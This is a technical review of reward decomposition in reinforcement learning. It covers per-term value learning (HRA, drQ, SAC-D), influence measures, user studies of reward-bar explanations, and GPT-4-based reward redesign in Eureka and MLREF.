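Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave each reward function its own subagent, which learns action values for that reward alone. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' values for each action and picks the action with the highest total. If every subagent learns with Sarsa, which updates towards the value of the action the whole agent takes next, the combined agent learns a globally optimal policy. If the subagents instead use Q-learning, which updates towards the value of the next action that is best for each subagent's own reward, the combined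 behaviour is suboptimal.

van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, used the second rule on purpose. Their Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) is a network with a separate output, or head, for each reward term, and each head's target uses that head's own best next action. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call this rule "local-max". *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) contrasts it with a rule in which all the heads share one next action:

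$$a'_i = \arg\max_a Q_i(s',a) \qquad\text{or}\qquad a' = \arg\max_a \sum_j Q_j(s',a).$$

The following invented example shows what goes wrong with the first rule. A robot stands between two exits, each one step away. The left exit pays 10 under one reward term, the right exit pays 10 under another, and leaving by either ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the heads learn these values:

| Action | Left-exit term | Right-exit term | Sum |
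| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go left | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go right | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Waiting gets the highest sum because one head predicts future reward if the robot goes left next, while the other predicts it if the robot goes right next, and the robot can't do both. The robot waits at every step and never collects anything. If both heads had to use the same next action, waiting would be worth 9 and the robot would leave at once.

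Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, found this failure in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. In the cell directly below a treasure, the HRA policy moved right into a wall until the episode ran out. Moving up would have collected the treasure and ended the episode. The separate values showed that, for each of the other three actions, HRA predicted the treasure reward plus an additional reward for gold, although the policy never went to get either.

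van Seijen and colleagues knew that the summed values were "generally not consistent" with the best policy. They wanted faster learning, and a head that deals with a single object has a much simpler function to learn. In one test, an agent collected five fruits on a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible fruit locations and one head for each. HRA learned considerably faster than a standard algorithm, DQN, with the same network. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, it scored 25,304 points from the fixed starting position, compared with 15,693 for a human player. That version also used a good deal of knowledge about the game, including the position of every object.

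For their best fruit-collection result and for Ms. Pac-Man, van Seijen and colleagues trained the heads to predict the reward that would follow if the agent moved at random after its first action. All the heads then evaluate the same policy, so their values add up correctly to the value of that random policy, which the agent doesn't follow. A breakdown of these values can explain the agent's choice, since the agent picks the action with the highest sum, but it doesn't predict the reward the agent will collect.

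The separate heads did help diagnose why scores in Ms. Pac-Man rose to about 10,000 and then fell. When only a few pellets were left, the values for avoiding ghosts far outweighed those for eating pellets, and the agent had trouble finishing levels. Rescaling the point-scoring values to between 0 and 1 and cutting the ghost multiplier from −1,000 to −10 fixed the problem.

Juozapaitis and colleagues needed values that describe the policy they were explaining, so their method, drQ, updates every component's value using the same next action. They proved that each component's value converges to its correct value under the optimal policy if the algorithm keeps a separate table entry for every state-action pair and tries every pair often enough. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in Cliffworld the network version's values came very close to the exact ones.

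Explanations based on Sarsa can mislead because Sarsa learns the values of a policy that still explores, whereas engineers usually switch exploration off for testing. For a route along a cliff edge, Sarsa's predictions include some falls because the robot occasionally steps off while exploring, even if it never does in testing. Reducing exploration doesn't solve the problem, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the policy rejects, and Sarsa has to try those actions to learn their values.

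| Learning rule | Next action in the target | Policy that the values describe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sarsa for each term | the one the agent takes | the exploring policy |
| HRA | the best for each term separately | a different policy for each term |
| HRA, random version | the average over all actions | the random policy |
| drQ | the best for the weighted sum | the policy without exploration |

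### Reasons for and against an action

Once the component values describe the right policy, the simplest explanation of a choice is a subtraction. The *reward difference explanation* of Juozapaitis and colleagues lists, for each term, how much better or worse the chosen action $a_1$ is than an alternative $a_2$:

$$\Delta_i = w_i\big[Q_i(s,a_1) - Q_i(s,a_2)\big].$$

The last column of the table for the robot at the step is an explanation of this kind. Subtraction removes any value that doesn't depend on the choice, such as a survival bonus when both actions keep the robot upright for the same length of time.

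With a dozen terms, the list becomes hard to read. A *minimal sufficient explanation* keeps only the reasons needed to account for the preference. The critical positive reasons are the smallest set $M^+$ of positive differences whose sum exceeds $d$, the sum of the disadvantages of $a_1$. The critical negative reasons are the smallest set of disadvantages whose sum exceeds $v$, the sum of $M^+$ without its smallest member.

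Suppose that the differences are +4 for speed tracking, +3 for balance, −5 for torque and −1 for smoothness (invented numbers).

1. The disadvantages add up to $d = 5 + 1 = 6$.
2. The +4 is not enough to outweigh 6, but +4 and +3 together make 7, so both positive reasons are critical.
3. Without the +3, the remaining advantage is $v = 4$.
4. The −5 alone exceeds 4, so it is the only critical negative reason.

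The explanation is that the robot prefers this action for its tracking and balance, and that both are needed to outweigh the extra torque. It omits the −1 for smoothness. When one advantage is large enough on its own, the explanation is even shorter. For the robot at the step, it includes only the +8 for survival and the −4 for forward motion.

The explanation depends on how the designer divided the reward. If the code had split tracking into two terms of +2 each, the explanation would need three positive reasons, even though the total reward and the decision would be the same. The explanation also doesn't show how close the decision was. The advantages beat the disadvantages by only 7 to 6, so a prediction error of slightly more than 1 in any term could have reversed the preference. The margin and the typical prediction error are therefore worth reporting with the explanation.

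Juozapaitis and colleagues tried these explanations on Lunar Lander. Near the landing pad, the critical reasons for firing the main engine were the shaping terms for speed and distance from the pad, although the researchers had expected the crash penalty to matter most. Similarly, HRA's policy, which learned to crash, preferred to do nothing just before impact because this avoided penalties for fuel, speed and tilting.

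### Adding component values to soft actor-critic

A reward difference explanation compares two particular actions. Lunar Lander has four in the version that Juozapaitis and colleagues used, but a robot with continuous torques has infinitely many, and choosing one to compare with is somewhat arbitrary. MacGlashan and colleagues extended component values to such robots through *actor-critic* algorithms, which train one network (the actor) to choose actions and another (the critic) to predict $Q$. Their recipe has three steps:

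1. Give the critic one output for each reward term.
2. Update each output as the original algorithm would, using that term's reward.
3. Multiply the outputs by their weights, add them up, and train the actor on the sum as before.

They applied the recipe to soft actor-critic (SAC) and called the result SAC-D. SAC's bonus for randomness becomes one more reward term, $-\gamma\alpha\log\pi(a' \mid s')$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. (The paper's pseudocode omits the minus sign, but its formula for ordinary SAC includes it.) SAC-D's breakdown therefore includes the bonus, which is missing from an environment's log.

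The plain recipe performed clearly worse than SAC, partly because SAC has two critics. The actor searches for actions with high predicted values, so it tends to find the ones that a critic overestimates. To counteract this, SAC trains two critics and uses the lower prediction. With several terms, an engineer might take the lower prediction for each term, but the result is too pessimistic. Suppose that the critics make these invented predictions:

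| | Forward | Control | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critic 1 | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| Critic 2 | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| Lower value for each term | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| SAC-D | 10 | −4 | 6 |

Neither critic predicts a total as low as 4. SAC-D uses all the predictions from the critic with the lower weighted total.

The terms also share most of a network, so an update that improves the prediction for one term can make another worse, and a term with very large errors can dominate. MacGlashan and colleagues addressed this with *conflict-averse gradient descent* (CAGrad), a technique from multi-task learning. CAGrad weights the terms' updates, rather than averaging them, so that the term that would improve least improves as much as possible. In practice, it gave less weight to the terms with the largest errors.

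They compared the variants on eight simulated tasks (Lunar Lander, two versions of Bipedal Walker, Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid), with ten training runs for each. They kept the settings that earlier researchers had published for SAC. The training speeds are for the harder Bipedal Walker:

| Variant | Performance relative to SAC | Training steps per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | | 174 |
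| SAC-D, plain recipe | clearly worse overall | not reported |
| SAC-D, corrected use of two critics | similar or slightly worse, but much worse on Ant | 142 |
| SAC-D with CAGrad | slightly better overall, with a wider spread | 26 |

The corrected SAC-D reduces training speed by 18%, and adding CAGrad makes training nearly seven times slower than SAC. CAGrad clearly outperformed SAC on the harder Bipedal Walker, including when the researchers repeated the comparison with data collection and training in lockstep. They don't claim that decomposition improves learning in general.

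SAC-D does worse than SAC on Ant, and the same may happen with other robots that seldom fall. Even an untrained Ant policy rarely ends an episode early, so the stored experience contains few early endings. When one does occur, the forward, survival and control rewards all stop together, and SAC-D's prediction for each has a large error. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that SAC does better because the errors partly cancel in its single prediction. When they removed early endings from the task, the gap between SAC-D and SAC shrank considerably.

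### Influence

With one value surface per term, it is possible to measure how much each term affects the choice of a continuous action. The ideal measure of a term's *influence* would be how far the best policy's action moves after retraining without the term. That would take a full training run for every term, so MacGlashan and colleagues make two approximations. They keep the current policy's value functions and remove the term from the sum:

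$$Q_{\neg i}(s,a) = \sum_{j \ne i} w_j Q_j(s,a).$$

Then, instead of searching for the best action with and without the term, they compare the direction and size of a single improvement step from the policy's current action $\bar a$:

$$I_i(s) = \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,\bar a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,\bar a) \big\rVert,$$

where $\lambda$ is the step size. To compare terms, they divide each influence by the sum of all of them, which gives a *fractional influence*.

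Since $Q$ and $Q_{\neg i}$ differ only by $w_i Q_i$, the formula simplifies to

$$I_i(s) = \lambda\,\lvert w_i\rvert\,\big\lVert \nabla_a Q_i(s,\bar a)\big\rVert.$$

Influence is therefore the steepness of a term's weighted value around the current action. A term can contribute most of the value and still have no influence, if the robot collects it whatever it does. Here is an invented case with a single action $a$ and weights of 1:

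$$Q_1 = -(a-1)^2, \qquad Q_2 = -9a^2, \qquad Q_3 = 100.$$

The sum is highest at $a = 0.1$.

| Term | Value at $a = 0.1$ | Shift of the best action if removed | Slope at $a = 0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.81 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −0.09 | 0.9 | −1.8 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Term 3 provides almost all the value but has no effect on the action. Removing term 1 would barely change the best action, because term 2 outweighs it. Removing term 2 would move the best action from 0.1 to 1.

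The slope, however, gives terms 1 and 2 the same influence. This happens whenever only two terms vary with the action and the policy has found the peak of their sum, because their slopes must cancel there. With more terms, no slope at a peak can be larger than all the others combined, so no term's fractional influence can exceed one half. A larger share means that the action is not at such a peak, perhaps because training is incomplete or the action has reached a torque limit. To find which term outweighs which in a trained policy, it is better to use the version before the second approximation and search for the best action with and without each term. This takes more computation but no retraining.

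Influence also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a term pushes the torque up or down. The slopes themselves contain that information.

### Diagnoses in Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker

MacGlashan and colleagues used component values and influence to diagnose several problems. Their agents eventually learned good policies on both tasks without the fixes, so the examples mainly illustrate this kind of diagnosis.

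**The delayed landing reward.** In Lunar Lander, the predicted values of most reward terms matched the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect, but the prediction for the landing reward stayed flat at the end of the episode when it should have risen. The simulator gives this reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations don't change in between. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 100 has a discounted value of 78 when it is 25 steps away and 99 when it is one step away, but the critic could not distinguish these situations.

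To fix the predictions, the researchers added an observation that counts the steps since the lander stopped moving. They tested it by recording 2,000 episodes from an existing policy and training two new predictors, one with the extra observation and one without. Over the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings, the extra observation reduced the typical error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.52 to 0.996. The policy was the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that the missing observation caused the bad predictions, though it doesn't show that the lander would land any better.

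Once the agent had learned to land, its predicted value for the crash term drifted above and below zero, although a crash penalty can never be positive. Capping the targets at zero and penalising positive predictions kept the predictions negative. The policy learned no faster, but the breakdown became easier to interpret. The effect was strongest when the researchers cut the stored experience from 1,000,000 steps to 20,000, the setting they used for the comparison.

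Juozapaitis and colleagues had seen a more extreme version with HRA, which predicted huge positive values for terms that can only be negative. They traced the problem to Adam, the standard method for updating neural networks. It produced small positive values early in training, and the targets then amplified them. Positive values would not have looked suspicious in a sum of all the terms.

In results averaged over ten Lunar Lander training runs, the landing reward had little influence early in training, and the crash penalty's influence started high and then fell. The shaping terms for position, angle and velocity remained influential throughout, which MacGlashan and colleagues interpret as possible overreliance on shaping. Juozapaitis and colleagues found a consistent result using a different algorithm and measure. But relying on shaping isn't necessarily a fault, because some forms of shaping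 leave the best policy unchanged.

In Bipedal Walker Hardcore, which adds obstacles and pits to the walking task, some policies got stuck standing still early in training. Mania and colleagues saw the same behaviour in policies with a survival bonus. At this stage, the failure penalty discouraged walking because it had much more influence than forward progress, for which the predicted reward was close to zero. A robot that moves at random falls far more often than it walks, so the critic learns to predict the penalty for falling long before it learns to predict the reward for moving.

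The researchers started the failure penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1 during training. Over the first 200,000 updates, in ten runs, the robots made significantly more forward progress than with a constant weight. Decomposition makes such a schedule easy to apply. The critic predicts each term without its weight, so changing the weight doesn't alter the rewards in the critic's targets or the stored experience. This diagnosis is the most convincing one because the researchers inferred a cause from the influence plots, and reducing it had the expected effect on behaviour.

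Influence can also show when a reward term matters within an episode. In one run of a trained Bipedal Walker policy, forward progress had more influence than the failure penalty except twice, once when the robot was in danger of falling into a pit and once when it stood still at an obstacle it couldn't get past. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that the policy prefers standing to falling when it can't move forward, and that more exploration might help if the obstacle is passable.

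### Limits, especially for robots trained with PPO

The method needs a reward with several terms. MacGlashan and colleagues studied only weighted sums, so their derivation doesn't cover the clipped and multiplied rewards common in legged locomotion. The predictions also apply only to the current policy. Influence measures how much removing a term would change the policy's next improvement step, and retraining without that term could change the robot's behaviour by much more or much less.

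In practice, the method best suits algorithms that learn $Q$. PPO, the usual choice for legged robots, updates the policy from the rewards that followed each action. It normally learns only how good a state is on average, without a separate value for each action. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that the component predictions are less closely linked to the policy's decisions in methods that use observed returns. Influence can't be computed without a model of $Q$.

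An engineer can still freeze a PPO policy and train a component critic for it afterwards. The critic would predict each action's consequences under that policy and could show, for example, that a long step uses more torque but prevents falls. But PPO never used those predictions, so they don't explain how training produced the robot's choices. Splitting the advantages by reward term is closer to the training signal. If PPO's critic predicts each term separately, the advantage of every action in the training data is a weighted sum of per-term advantages, at least before normalisation and provided the reward is not clipped.

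Even SAC-D's component values are predictions and can be wrong, so the engineer should compare them with the rewards the robot goes on to collect, as in the landing example, before interpreting them. This check covers only the actions the robot takes. To check the value of a rejected action, the engineer has to reset the simulator to the same state, force that action, and let the policy continue from there.

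### Which part of the observation matters

An engineer who knows that the crash term decided an action still doesn't know what the policy was responding to. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) try to connect each reward term to the parts of the observation that drive it. One of their test tasks is the video game Gopher, in which a farmer earns 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole.

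They first applied a common technique that highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Just after the farmer filled a hole, the scoreboard had the most effect on the component value for hole-filling. The score changes because the farmer filled the hole, so the highlighted region was an effect of the reward, not a cause.

Their own method learns a mask for each term, which blocks out part of the observation. In the version called R-Mask, the network predicts the rewards from what remains visible. Other training objectives keep each mask small, discourage overlap between masks, and make the result insensitive to changes in irrelevant features. In Gopher, the masks picked out the farmer and the gopher. R-Mask received only the total reward and had to learn how to divide it, so the researchers had to match the masks to the rewards afterwards. A second version, Q-Mask,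 learns the component values from the masked observation. It matched the known causes better in a small grid world, but its masks were less clear in Gopher.

Lu and colleagues tested the masks by checking how often the agent would choose the same action from the masked observation as from the full one. With R-Mask, the actions matched for 85% of decisions in Gopher but only 66% in Ms. Pac-Man. Removing the objectives that favour small, separate masks raised the Ms. Pac-Man figure to 88%, so the masks produced with those objectives left out information that the agent needed for many of its decisions. Lu and colleagues also report difficulties when rewards depend on each other, which is a concern for legged robots, where the same joint movements affect speed, energy and balance.

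### When each reward will arrive

A component value also hides timing. A value of −20 for falling might mean a small chance of a fall in the next second or a larger chance later on. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split each component value further, into the amount expected at each future step. If $O_{i,h}(s,a)$ is the expected amount of term $i$ after $h$ steps, then

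$$Q_i^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h\, O_{i,h}(s,a).$$

The method learns a separate value function for each time horizon. The difference between the values for two successive horizons, divided by the appropriate power of $\gamma$, gives the expected reward at the step that the longer horizon adds. Computing the reward indirectly lets the method learn from data from a more exploratory policy, so it can also make predictions for actions that the policy being studied rejects.

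Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a small simulated taxi task. The taxi earns 10 for picking up a passenger and 20 for dropping them off, and loses 100 if it runs out of fuel. Each attempted move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the method predicted a pick-up at steps 4 to 5 and a drop-off at around steps 9 to 10, with some risk of running out at step 10. With 9 units, it predicted that the taxi would refuel first and drop the passenger off between steps 23 and 29. The researchers suggest that an engineer who finds the first plan too risky could raise the penalty for running out.

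Ruggeri and colleagues could calculate the exact answers for this task, and the typical error in a predicted probability was 0.01 to 0.02 for most events. Some errors were much larger, especially for actions that the policy rejected. For those actions, the worst error, averaged over ten training runs, was 0.44 for drop-offs and 0.78 for moves. Ruggeri and colleagues call the explanations reliable, which is fair on average. But an explanation of why the taxi went south instead of east depends on the prediction for the rejected action, and for some states that prediction was badly wrong.

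Applying the method to legged robots would take a lot of computation. A reward with 12 terms and a horizon of 100 steps would need 1,200 predictions for every state and action. At 50 control steps per second, that horizon covers two seconds, and with a discount factor of 0.99 it leaves out 37% of the discounted value of a constant reward. Ruggeri and colleagues list continuous problems as future work.

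## How well people and language models use breakdowns

Accurate component values help only if the reader draws the right conclusions from them. Researchers have tested this with people, mostly by showing them the component values behind a game-playing policy's choices, and with language models, by having them rewrite a reward function after seeing how each term changed during training.

### Describing a policy and predicting its next move

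In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had studied AI, to watch a policy play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the policy had to attack one of four objects. Participants predicted which one it would attack, then saw its choice. One group also saw *reward bars*, which showed the component value of each of six reward terms for every possible attack. A second group saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the policy's predictions. A third group saw both, and a control group saw only the game and the score.

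At the end, participants described in writing how the policy made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who had seen reward bars, with or without the maps, scored higher than people who had not (p = 0.012). But only the group that saw both the bars and the maps scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005).

Reward bars helped participants notice some points more than others. Of the 46 participants who wrote that the policy maximises its score, 36 had seen the bars. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed an error in the policy's predictions. The policy predicted heavy penalties for harming friendly units even when it attacked an enemy, although it appeared to attack friendly units only when it had no other option. The error arose because Sarsa's values still reflected random attacks on friendly units during exploration. An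 engineer would want to find this kind of fault, but only about one in eight of those who saw the bars reported it.

Of the 13 participants who mentioned that the policy considers future reward, nine had seen the bars. This pattern is weaker, because about half of all participants had seen the bars, and a group of 13 would include nine or more of them by chance about 13% of the time.

Explanations did not reliably help people predict the policy's next move. Accuracy varied widely between decision points and didn't improve over the session. At one point, the policy chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and every participant who had seen only reward bars guessed wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these participants needed the saliency maps to see how much the policy's own health mattered. At another point, the policy attacked an enemy fort instead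 of protecting a friend. Few participants predicted this, and about two thirds of those who did had seen the bars.

More information sometimes made predictions worse. At three of the 14 decision points, people who saw both bars and maps had the lowest accuracy and the control group had the highest. Seeing both also added more time than the sum of what bars and maps each added alone. People who saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

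### Ranking a policy's priorities

Reward bars did better when people had to identify a policy's top priority. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran one study with a highway driving simulator (127 participants after screening) and one with Ms. Pac-Man (159). For each environment, they trained several policies with different rewards. Participants compared pairs of reward terms, such as driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane, and said which one, if either, the policy prioritised.

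Every participant saw a summary of the policy's behaviour. Half saw moments picked at random from recorded episodes, and the other half saw moments picked with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects moments when the choice of action makes a large difference to the predicted return. Within each half, some participants saw short videos and others saw still images with reward bars.

The bars improved accuracy in both studies. Every comparison between a group with bars and a group without had a p-value below 0.02 in the driving study and below 0.001 in Ms. Pac-Man. Moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS improved accuracy over random moments only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only for participants without bars. Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars made no significant difference overall, but it may have helped when a policy's priorities were close. The table shows the share of participants who got two comparisons of close priorities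 right.

| What participants saw | Driving: speeding up over changing lanes | Ms. Pac-Man: blue ghosts over normal pills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random moments | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with bars | 55% | 31% |

Guessing among the three possible answers would be right about a third of the time. Even the best group did no better than guessing on the Ms. Pac-Man comparison, where the component values for ghosts and pills were almost equal.

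The Ms. Pac-Man result is also less impressive than it looks from its p-values, because participants with bars saw some of the same numbers that the researchers had used to work out the correct answers. The researchers had watched each policy play and looked at its component values, because they could not tell what it preferred from the rewards alone. A policy trained with equal weights, for example, concentrated on normal pills, which are worth the least individually but are by far the most common. The driving study is better evidence because its correct answers came from the training rewards. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited their task too well.

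Their policies also used HRA, so the bars show the numbers behind each choice but don't forecast what the policy will collect.

Reward bars don't show what happens after an action. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, added videos that follow two cars for seven steps, one taking the policy's chosen action and the other taking its next-best action. In two studies with the same driving simulator, people who saw both the videos and the bars ranked the policy's priorities better than people who saw only one.

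Being able to rank priorities doesn't necessarily help someone choose a policy. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested a different kind of explanation, which alters an image of the game until the policy would choose another action. These explanations improved participants' understanding of the policies' strategies but did not help them pick a suitable policy for a given task. Engineers usually have to make that choice, and the studies of reward bars did not test it.

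### Identifying a goal from predicted rewards

In the more recent *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to infer the training reward itself from four kinds of explanation. They had trained four Ms. Pac-Man policies, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible.

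| Explanation | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% |
| Predicted reward at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

The predicted rewards split the return by time rather than by reward term. Participants who saw them beat guessing mostly because of the policy that tried to lose a life. It was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could identify it by the minus sign, and 50.5% did. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance. People could apparently read the sign of a reward but not infer its source from its size and timing. Labelling the reward terms would have made the source obvious, but the test would then mostly have measured whether people could read the labels.

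Participants' ratings of how easy an explanation was to use, and how well they understood it, did not correlate with their accuracy, and they were generally overconfident. Similarly, Septon and colleagues found that reward bars made people more accurate than videos did, but no more confident or satisfied. An engineer who finds a breakdown clear may therefore still be misreading it.

These results may not apply to engineers, because the participants were mostly laypeople looking at explanations of single moments in simple games. Engineers know more and usually work from averages over many episodes.

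### Reward reflection in Eureka

Language models have used averages of that kind. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, built a system in which GPT-4 writes reward functions for simulated robots. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and writes 16 candidate reward functions. Each has to return its terms separately as well as the total.
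2. The system trains a policy on each candidate that runs and measures it with a *task score*, such as distance covered or the number of successes, which is separate from the reward.
3. For the best candidate, the system lists the value of every reward term at intervals during training, along with the task score, the average episode length, and the maximum, mean and minimum of each. The researchers call this *reward reflection*.
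4. GPT-4 reads the list and writes 16 new candidates. The process runs for five rounds, and the researchers repeat the whole search five times.

The resulting rewards outperformed human-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks. The prompt gives GPT-4 three rules for reading the list. If the success rate is always near zero, it must rewrite the whole reward function. If a term's values are "near identical throughout", the learning algorithm can't optimise the term as written, so GPT-4 should consider rescaling, rewriting or discarding it. If a term is much larger than the others, GPT-4 must rescale it.

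In an example from the paper's appendix, a simulated hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. The task score is the number of successes in a row, and the reward has a single term, for rotation. After the first checkpoint, this term stayed between 0.30 and 0.34 while the task score rose from 0.83 to 8.83. By the second rule, the rotation term was not being optimised, yet the hand was achieving about ten times as many successes in a row. The term probably stayed flat because the simulator sets a new target after each success. A faster hand gets new targets sooner, so its average distance from the target need not shrink.

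GPT-4 did not apply the rule rigidly. It called the rotation term "mostly adequate" and added a penalty for large angular velocities, meant to encourage stable spinning. But if the object's angular velocity $\omega$ is above 5, the penalty in the code is

$$\exp(-10(\omega - 5)),$$

and otherwise it is zero. The penalty is close to 1 just above the threshold, 0.007 at 5.5, and practically zero at 6. It therefore discourages a narrow range of speeds and leaves very fast spinning unpunished. The best score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43.

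GPT-4 also missed a possible flaw in the rotation term. The simulator represents an orientation by four numbers, and reversing all four signs gives the same orientation. But the formula gives a perfectly aligned object a reward of 1 with one set of signs and almost 0 with the other. The logged averages can't show this, though an average that stays near 1/3 would be a reason to check.

### Removing the per-term feedback

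To test how much the breakdown helps, Ma and colleagues also ran Eureka with only the task score at each checkpoint as feedback. They normalised the results so that 0 corresponds to training directly on the task score and 1 to training on the human-written reward. Removing reward reflection cut the normalised score by 28.6%, averaged over nine tasks from the Isaac Gym simulator and over independent searches. The loss was greater for robots with more joints and sensors.

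This is good evidence that breakdowns help a language model redesign a reward when a separate task score exists. Both versions generated the same number of candidates and kept the best, so extra trial and error can't explain the gap. But the reduced feedback also left out episode lengths, which may account for some of the gap.

The result doesn't show that GPT-4 correctly diagnosed what was wrong. Suppose its edits were random and the scores of the 16 new candidates were normally distributed around the old score. On average, the best of them would beat the old score by about 1.8 standard deviations. Feedback can therefore improve the outcome just by making good edits a little more common or by making the edits more varied. A more direct test would be to shuffle the labels on the term values given to the model. If the scores were just as high, the model could not have been relying on information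 about particular terms.

The method also depends on the task score to reject bad edits, and that score may be incomplete. In another experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and wrote the feedback for GPT-4. The resulting policy ran somewhat more slowly than the one Eureka had found by maximising speed, but a large majority of 20 people preferred its gait.

### Reasons a term can stay flat

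Three other examples in the paper's appendix include flat terms, apparently for different reasons. The explanations in this table are inferences from the published code and numbers, not the researchers' own.

| Task | Flat term | Probable reason | Best task score before and after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid running | Posture, 3.25 to 3.31 | The robot is upright on nearly every step that counts | 3.79, 4.37 |
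| Throwing an object from one hand to the other | Rotation error, 2.19 to 2.22 | The policy doesn't control rotation, and the task doesn't require it | 0.33, 0.64 |
| Pouring from a kettle | Kettle close to bucket, −0.02 to 0.04 | The policy rarely meets the condition for earning the reward | 0.11, 0.91 |

**Already satisfied.** The humanoid's posture reward was the exponential of its torso height, so 3.27 corresponds to about 1.2 metres. If a fall ends the episode, as in most running tasks, the average includes hardly any steps on which the robot is down, so episode length is a better sign of falls. It levelled off at under 140 steps. GPT-4 concluded that posture had little effect on learning and changed the formula to $\exp(h/10)$, where $h$ is the height in metres. With the new formula, lowering the torso from 1.2 to 0.8 metres cuts the term by only 4%, instead of a third. The edit also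 rescaled the speed term and added an energy penalty, so the higher score is weak evidence about the effect of the posture change.

**Ignored.** In the throwing task, the rotation error is the angle between the object's orientation and a target. For two orientations chosen at random, the average angle is

$$\frac{\pi}{2} + \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 2.21 \text{ radians},$$

which matches the logged values. The second rule was right here, since the policy was doing no better than chance. GPT-4 wrote that it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance term alone, but its code did neither. The old reward was $\exp(-10d - 0.2\theta)$ and the new one was $\exp(-12.5d - 0.1\theta)$, where $d$ is the distance to the target and $\theta$ the rotation error. The edit halved the effect of rotation and raised that of distance. The success rate nearly doubled, perhaps because success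 in this task depends only on distance.

The kettle task rewards bringing the kettle's spout close to the bucket, but only while both hands are near their handles, meaning that each hand's five fingertip distances add up to less than 0.7. The right hand's total averaged about 0.4 for most of training, but the left hand's average was above 0.7 at nine of the ten checkpoints. The spout term was flat because the left hand was usually too far away, as the same breakdown showed. GPT-4 did not mention the left hand. It increased the reward for bringing the kettle and bucket together, and this worked very well. The success rate had been near zero throughout training, so the first rule called for a completely new reward function, but GPT-4 kept all three terms and mainly changed their scales.

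A term can also be flat because it counterbalances another term, like the second term in the invented example about influence. A survival bonus also stays flat when no robot falls, but removing it could restore the incentive to fall early.

A few easy comparisons help distinguish these cases, which the list of checkpoint values doesn't do by itself. A term near its highest possible value is probably satisfied, one that matches a random policy's value is probably ignored, and one that is exactly zero on most steps may have a condition the policy can't meet. Finding out whether a term is limiting another usually requires changing its weight and retraining.

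The third rule, about large terms, has a similar weakness because a term can have a large average without influencing the policy's actions.

These examples all come from an early version of GPT-4, and newer models may write code that matches their explanations more often. But even a better model could not tell why a reward term is flat from its curve alone.

### Crediting individual terms in MLREF

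Eureka treats each reward function as a whole, so a good term can disappear when GPT-4 rewrites the rest. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) keeps a permanent collection of named reward terms, called modules. After each round of training, a language model analyses how each module's reward changed and decides which modules to add, remove, modify or rewrite. If none of the new versions performs nearly as well as the best so far, the system goes back to the earlier collection.

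The system sets each module's weight partly from the language model's opinion and partly from a *correlation credit*, which measures how closely the module's reward followed the task score during training:

1. It smooths both curves over 30 training steps.
2. It computes their correlation, pairing each reward with the task score between 0 and 10 steps later, and keeps the highest of the 11 results.
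3. It does the same for the changes in both curves over 30 steps, and averages the two correlations.

The five modules with the best combined scores, including a bonus for modules it has seldom tried, make up the next reward function.

This is more systematic than asking a model to look for trends in a breakdown, but it doesn't measure how much a term contributes to learning. Many quantities improve as a robot learns to walk, whether or not they are rewarded, as foot slip did in Fu and colleagues' experiments. A module that rewarded low foot slip would have correlated well with progress in those experiments, even though it wasn't needed.

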